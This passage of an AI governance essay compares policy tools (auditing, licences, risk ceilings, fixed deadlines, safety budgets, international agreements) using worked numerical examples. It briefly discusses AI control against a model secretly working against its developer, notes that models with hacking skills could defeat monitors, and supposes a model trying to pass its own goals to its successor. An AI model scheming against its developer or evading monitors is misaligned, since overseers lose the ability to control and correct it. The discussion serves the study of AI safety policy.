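Offsetting depends on what a developer believes, so one remedy is to give it better information. Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, who have less reason than the developer to find a system safe. They also want researchers to say whether a technique is likely to keep working on stronger systems. They advise developers to offer powerful models through an interface the developer controls, so that it can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Because Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5, it could withdraw the model from everyone in June 2026, which would have been impossible if it had let people download it.

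These measures correct a false sense of security, but they don't help with the dangerous valley. In the earlier example, the developer deploys a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but society would want the chance below 1 percent. An auditor who correctly puts it at 5 percent only confirms the developer's decision to deploy.

For the valley, Guest and colleagues propose licences that a regulator can refuse. They also mention a windfall clause, under which a developer would give away profits above some very high level. In the example, the developer gains 1 from deployment and loses 10 in a catastrophe. If it had to give away half its gain, it would deploy only if the risk of catastrophe were below 5 percent. It would have to give away 90 percent to match society's threshold. A clause that applies only to very high profits would leave most deployment decisions unchanged.

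A government agency can evaluate models before release without having a licensing agency's power to block them. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require a US government agency to evaluate frontier models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. If it had too few staff, the agency might not finish its evaluations in time to inform anyone.

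Accurate estimates can also lead a developer to speed up if they show that the risk is lower than expected. Better information therefore works best together with a limit on pace or risk. Trammell similarly suggests policies that both make systems safer and cap their capabilities.

### Protecting systems that are coming anyway

Researchers can also reduce offsetting by choosing which systems to make safer. Trammell advises them, other things being equal, to work on systems that developers would deploy anyway, and to avoid making it much safer to deploy a stronger system that developers are holding back.

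Suppose a developer can release a medium system worth 10 units, with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, or a stronger one worth 14 units, with a 40 percent chance. Either system is worth nothing if it causes a catastrophe. The developer releases the one with the higher expected value.

| Safety work | Expected value, medium system | Expected value, stronger system | Chance of catastrophe from the system released |
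|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 8.4 | 10% |
| Halves the medium system's risk | 9.5 | 8.4 | 5% |
| Halves the stronger system's risk | 9.0 | 11.2 | 20% |

Halving the stronger system's risk is a reduction of 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for the other project. But it also makes the stronger system worth releasing, which doubles the overall chance of catastrophe.

Trammell also recommends work in areas where developers are slow to respond, and work that reduces risk by more than developers think. He is cautious about his main advice because developers are already working on the safety of systems they are about to release, so an outsider's contribution may just replace some of theirs.

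Cotton-Barratt (2024) gives another reason in *AI safety tax dynamics*, which argues that the danger will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. At that stage, AI might automate capability research much faster than safety research. Safety researchers who had concentrated on the next release might then have little to offer.

The right choice depends on how long developers will hold the stronger system back. If a rival is going to release it next year regardless, halving its risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent.

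### Ceilings and deadlines

The AI Futures Project would prefer a ceiling on risk to other limits, if governments could run it well. For example, each company might have to keep the existential risk it creates below 1 percent a month, as estimated by several outside assessors.

The group gets this figure from the 18-month scenario that Gan's models also use, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The group guesses that regulation could cut the chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

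A legal risk ceiling fixes how much risk companies may take. Better safety research lets them reach that level sooner, and so proceed sooner. A deadline sets the latest date for development, so if companies use all the time it allows, better research lowers the risk instead.

Gan works out what such a ceiling would require. He sets it at a combined hazard of 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety research, using the final model would alone carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would arrive after 11 days on average. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to meet the ceiling.

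If each halving takes six months, companies have to wait about 35 months (5.8 × 6). The next table compares a ceiling with a fixed 35-month wait, for slower and faster safety research.

| Time to halve the hazard | Wait under the ceiling | Final hazard after a fixed 35-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 70 months | About 7.5 times the ceiling |
| 6 months | 35 months | At the ceiling |
| 3 months | 17.5 months | One fifty-seventh of the ceiling |

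The fixed wait makes better use of good safety research. If the research becomes twice as productive, the fixed wait turns the whole gain into safety, while the ceiling lets companies turn it all into speed. But the ceiling protects better against disappointing research. If the research is half as productive as expected, the fixed wait lets through a system with about a 31 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first month. The ceiling would hold that system back for another 35 months.

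The six-month figure is only for illustration. In Gan's scenario, a halving takes about 8 months if safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, and 2.9 months if it gets all of it.

A government might want to promise both a ceiling and a deadline. Gan allows a delay of up to 12 months beyond the original 18, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. If each halving takes six months, the government would need 35 months to meet the ceiling but would have only 30 before the deadline, so it would have to break one of its promises.

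If all compute goes to safety research, Gan's scenario takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the time available. But development also needs compute, so in Gan's plan a lab spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the original path takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research.

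The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent for full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If productivity could be below 57 percent, no plan is guaranteed to keep both promises. Gan's results don't show whether any plan could guarantee both if the lowest possible productivity is between 57 and 69 percent.

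Better evidence about safety research reduces the value customers lose because of the promises. If regulators could rule out productivity lower than in the main scenario, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

A monthly ceiling on hazard also limits total risk only loosely. An industry that ran at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk under his plan is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on total hazard would control the overall risk more directly.

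The AI Futures Project likes ceilings partly because they slow development late, when systems are most dangerous but can also help with safety research. Gan's results suggest that this is risky. He tried ten versions of how safety research might work. Minimum compute shares for safety and customers always lowered the chance of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. Slowing development late helped when safety research became more productive as AI or compute grew, or when the danger continued after the final model arrived. Otherwise, it mainly added months spent with very dangerous systems.

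### Safety budgets

In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), Buck Shlegeris describes a developer with a limited "safety budget", the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. People who want more safety can try to increase the budget or find safeguards that reduce usefulness less.

Suppose each safeguard slows a developer down by 5 percent and halves its risk, and the developer will accept a 10 percent slowdown. It adopts two safeguards, which cut its risk from 16 to 4 percent. If researchers halve the slowdown from each safeguard, the developer can adopt four, and its risk falls to 1 percent. A developer with a fixed risk tolerance of 4 percent would instead keep two safeguards, and its slowdown would fall to 5 percent. So reducing the slowdown from each safeguard lowers risk when the developer accepts a fixed total slowdown, much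 as better research does when the developer waits a fixed time.

Shlegeris thinks the idea of a budget fits two situations. In one, a developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor it considers dangerous is a year behind. This developer may use some of the savings to move faster, but the advocate would have made the same choice.

In the other case, the developer cares less about the risk, but some people can make it compromise. For example, valued employees might threaten to quit unless the company accepts safeguards up to a certain cost. The employees can choose the safeguards that reduce risk most for that cost, so cheaper safeguards help here too.

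The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its critics will choose whatever calms them at the lowest cost. If outside assessors have to justify their findings to the public, the company will work on whatever the assessors can easily explain. Even if researchers make an excellent safeguard much cheaper, the company might still choose a more visible but less effective one.

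In such cases, Shlegeris recommends campaigning for particular safeguards and judging them by political feasibility as well as cost. He also favours techniques that still work when a company isn't sincere about safety. This is one reason he has worked on AI control, which tries to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe even if it is secretly working against its developer. He thinks outsiders can check control measures more reliably than alignment. A commenter on his essay worried that models with better hacking skills could defeat many of the monitors that AI control depends on.

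### Would anyone enforce a numerical cap?

In theory, a ceiling on risk should solve the problem of misdirected pressure, because a company would have to find the cheapest safeguards that actually reduce risk. Shlegeris doubts that governments will ever use one properly. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover per year. He argues that a government that believed this would take much more drastic action to coordinate with other countries, rather than debate which of the two numbers to allow. If a company did pass a risk test, he would therefore suspect that the assessment was wrong.

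The AI Futures Project's example shows why he finds such a rule hard to imagine. A risk of 1 percent a month for each company is about 11 percent a year, or about 30 percent a year for three companies combined. The group contrasts its 1 percent figure with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

If Shlegeris is right about the assessments, a ceiling loses its main advantage. Suppose assessors believe safety research halves the hazard every six months, but halving it actually takes 12 months. They will approve the final model after 35 months, when its hazard is about 7.5 times the ceiling. A fixed wait gives the same result when research progresses more slowly than expected.

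The best reply is that governments don't have to begin with a ceiling or rely on it alone. The AI Futures Project puts the ceiling last, after a temporary pause and then either minimum compute shares or a lag on the models used for research. None of the earlier measures requires anyone to estimate the risk of catastrophe. They could stay in force while assessors gained experience, and could limit the damage if the assessors were too lenient.

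A government might also accept a risk it finds appalling if it thinks the alternative is worse. The group chose its example by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, and 40 percent is still much better than 75. A risk ceiling can also account for events that simpler limits can't. If a company catches a model trying to give the next model its own goals, a risk ceiling gives the company a reason to shut the model down, while a compute limit would let the company keep using it.

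This reply is a good answer to the claim that a ceiling would be useless, but it doesn't show that the estimates would be reliable. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would put pressure on the assessors, that a hostile government could use the system against a company it disliked, and that a bad version could crowd out rules that are harder to cheat. So a ceiling makes sense only alongside a limit that doesn't depend on the same estimates.

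### Binding everyone

A limit on one developer does little to reduce the race effect, because its rivals can still speed up. In Gan's model of competing labs, all the labs share the hazard. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and democratic governments should set the rules.

Guest and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce racing. Developers could promise to share the benefits of powerful AI or to keep it out of military use, which would give others less reason to fear losing. Advocates could avoid describing AI risk in military terms, because people often assume that one country's security comes at another's expense. Governments could control access to very large computing clusters, and developers could protect their models from theft. The paper also proposes these last two measures for the bad principal problem. They would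 leave fewer organisations able to race, but would also concentrate power.

A national law can bind every company in one country and still leave foreign rivals free. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country with a follower six months behind. If both go at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. Without a follower, a risk ceiling in the leading country would lower that country's own risk from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down late and the follower has time to build equally dangerous systems.

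The type of rule also matters. If the leader instead spends 5 percent of its compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, the global risk falls to 41 percent, because the delay is spread over the whole period. But this result assumes the danger from both countries ends when one of them builds the final system. If the follower continues until it builds the system too, the risk is 86 percent, compared with 99 percent in a full-speed race.

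An international agreement could avoid the problem, but it becomes harder to maintain over time because both countries continue to add computing power during the pause. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months if it cheated two years later. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need more expensive monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

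Safety research can extend that period. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and each has more to lose by cheating, so the agreement remains worthwhile for about 25 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months. The exact figures depend on the values Gan assumed for winning, losing and cooperating, but joint safety research gives rivals a reason to stay slow, which a safeguard for only one side wouldn't.
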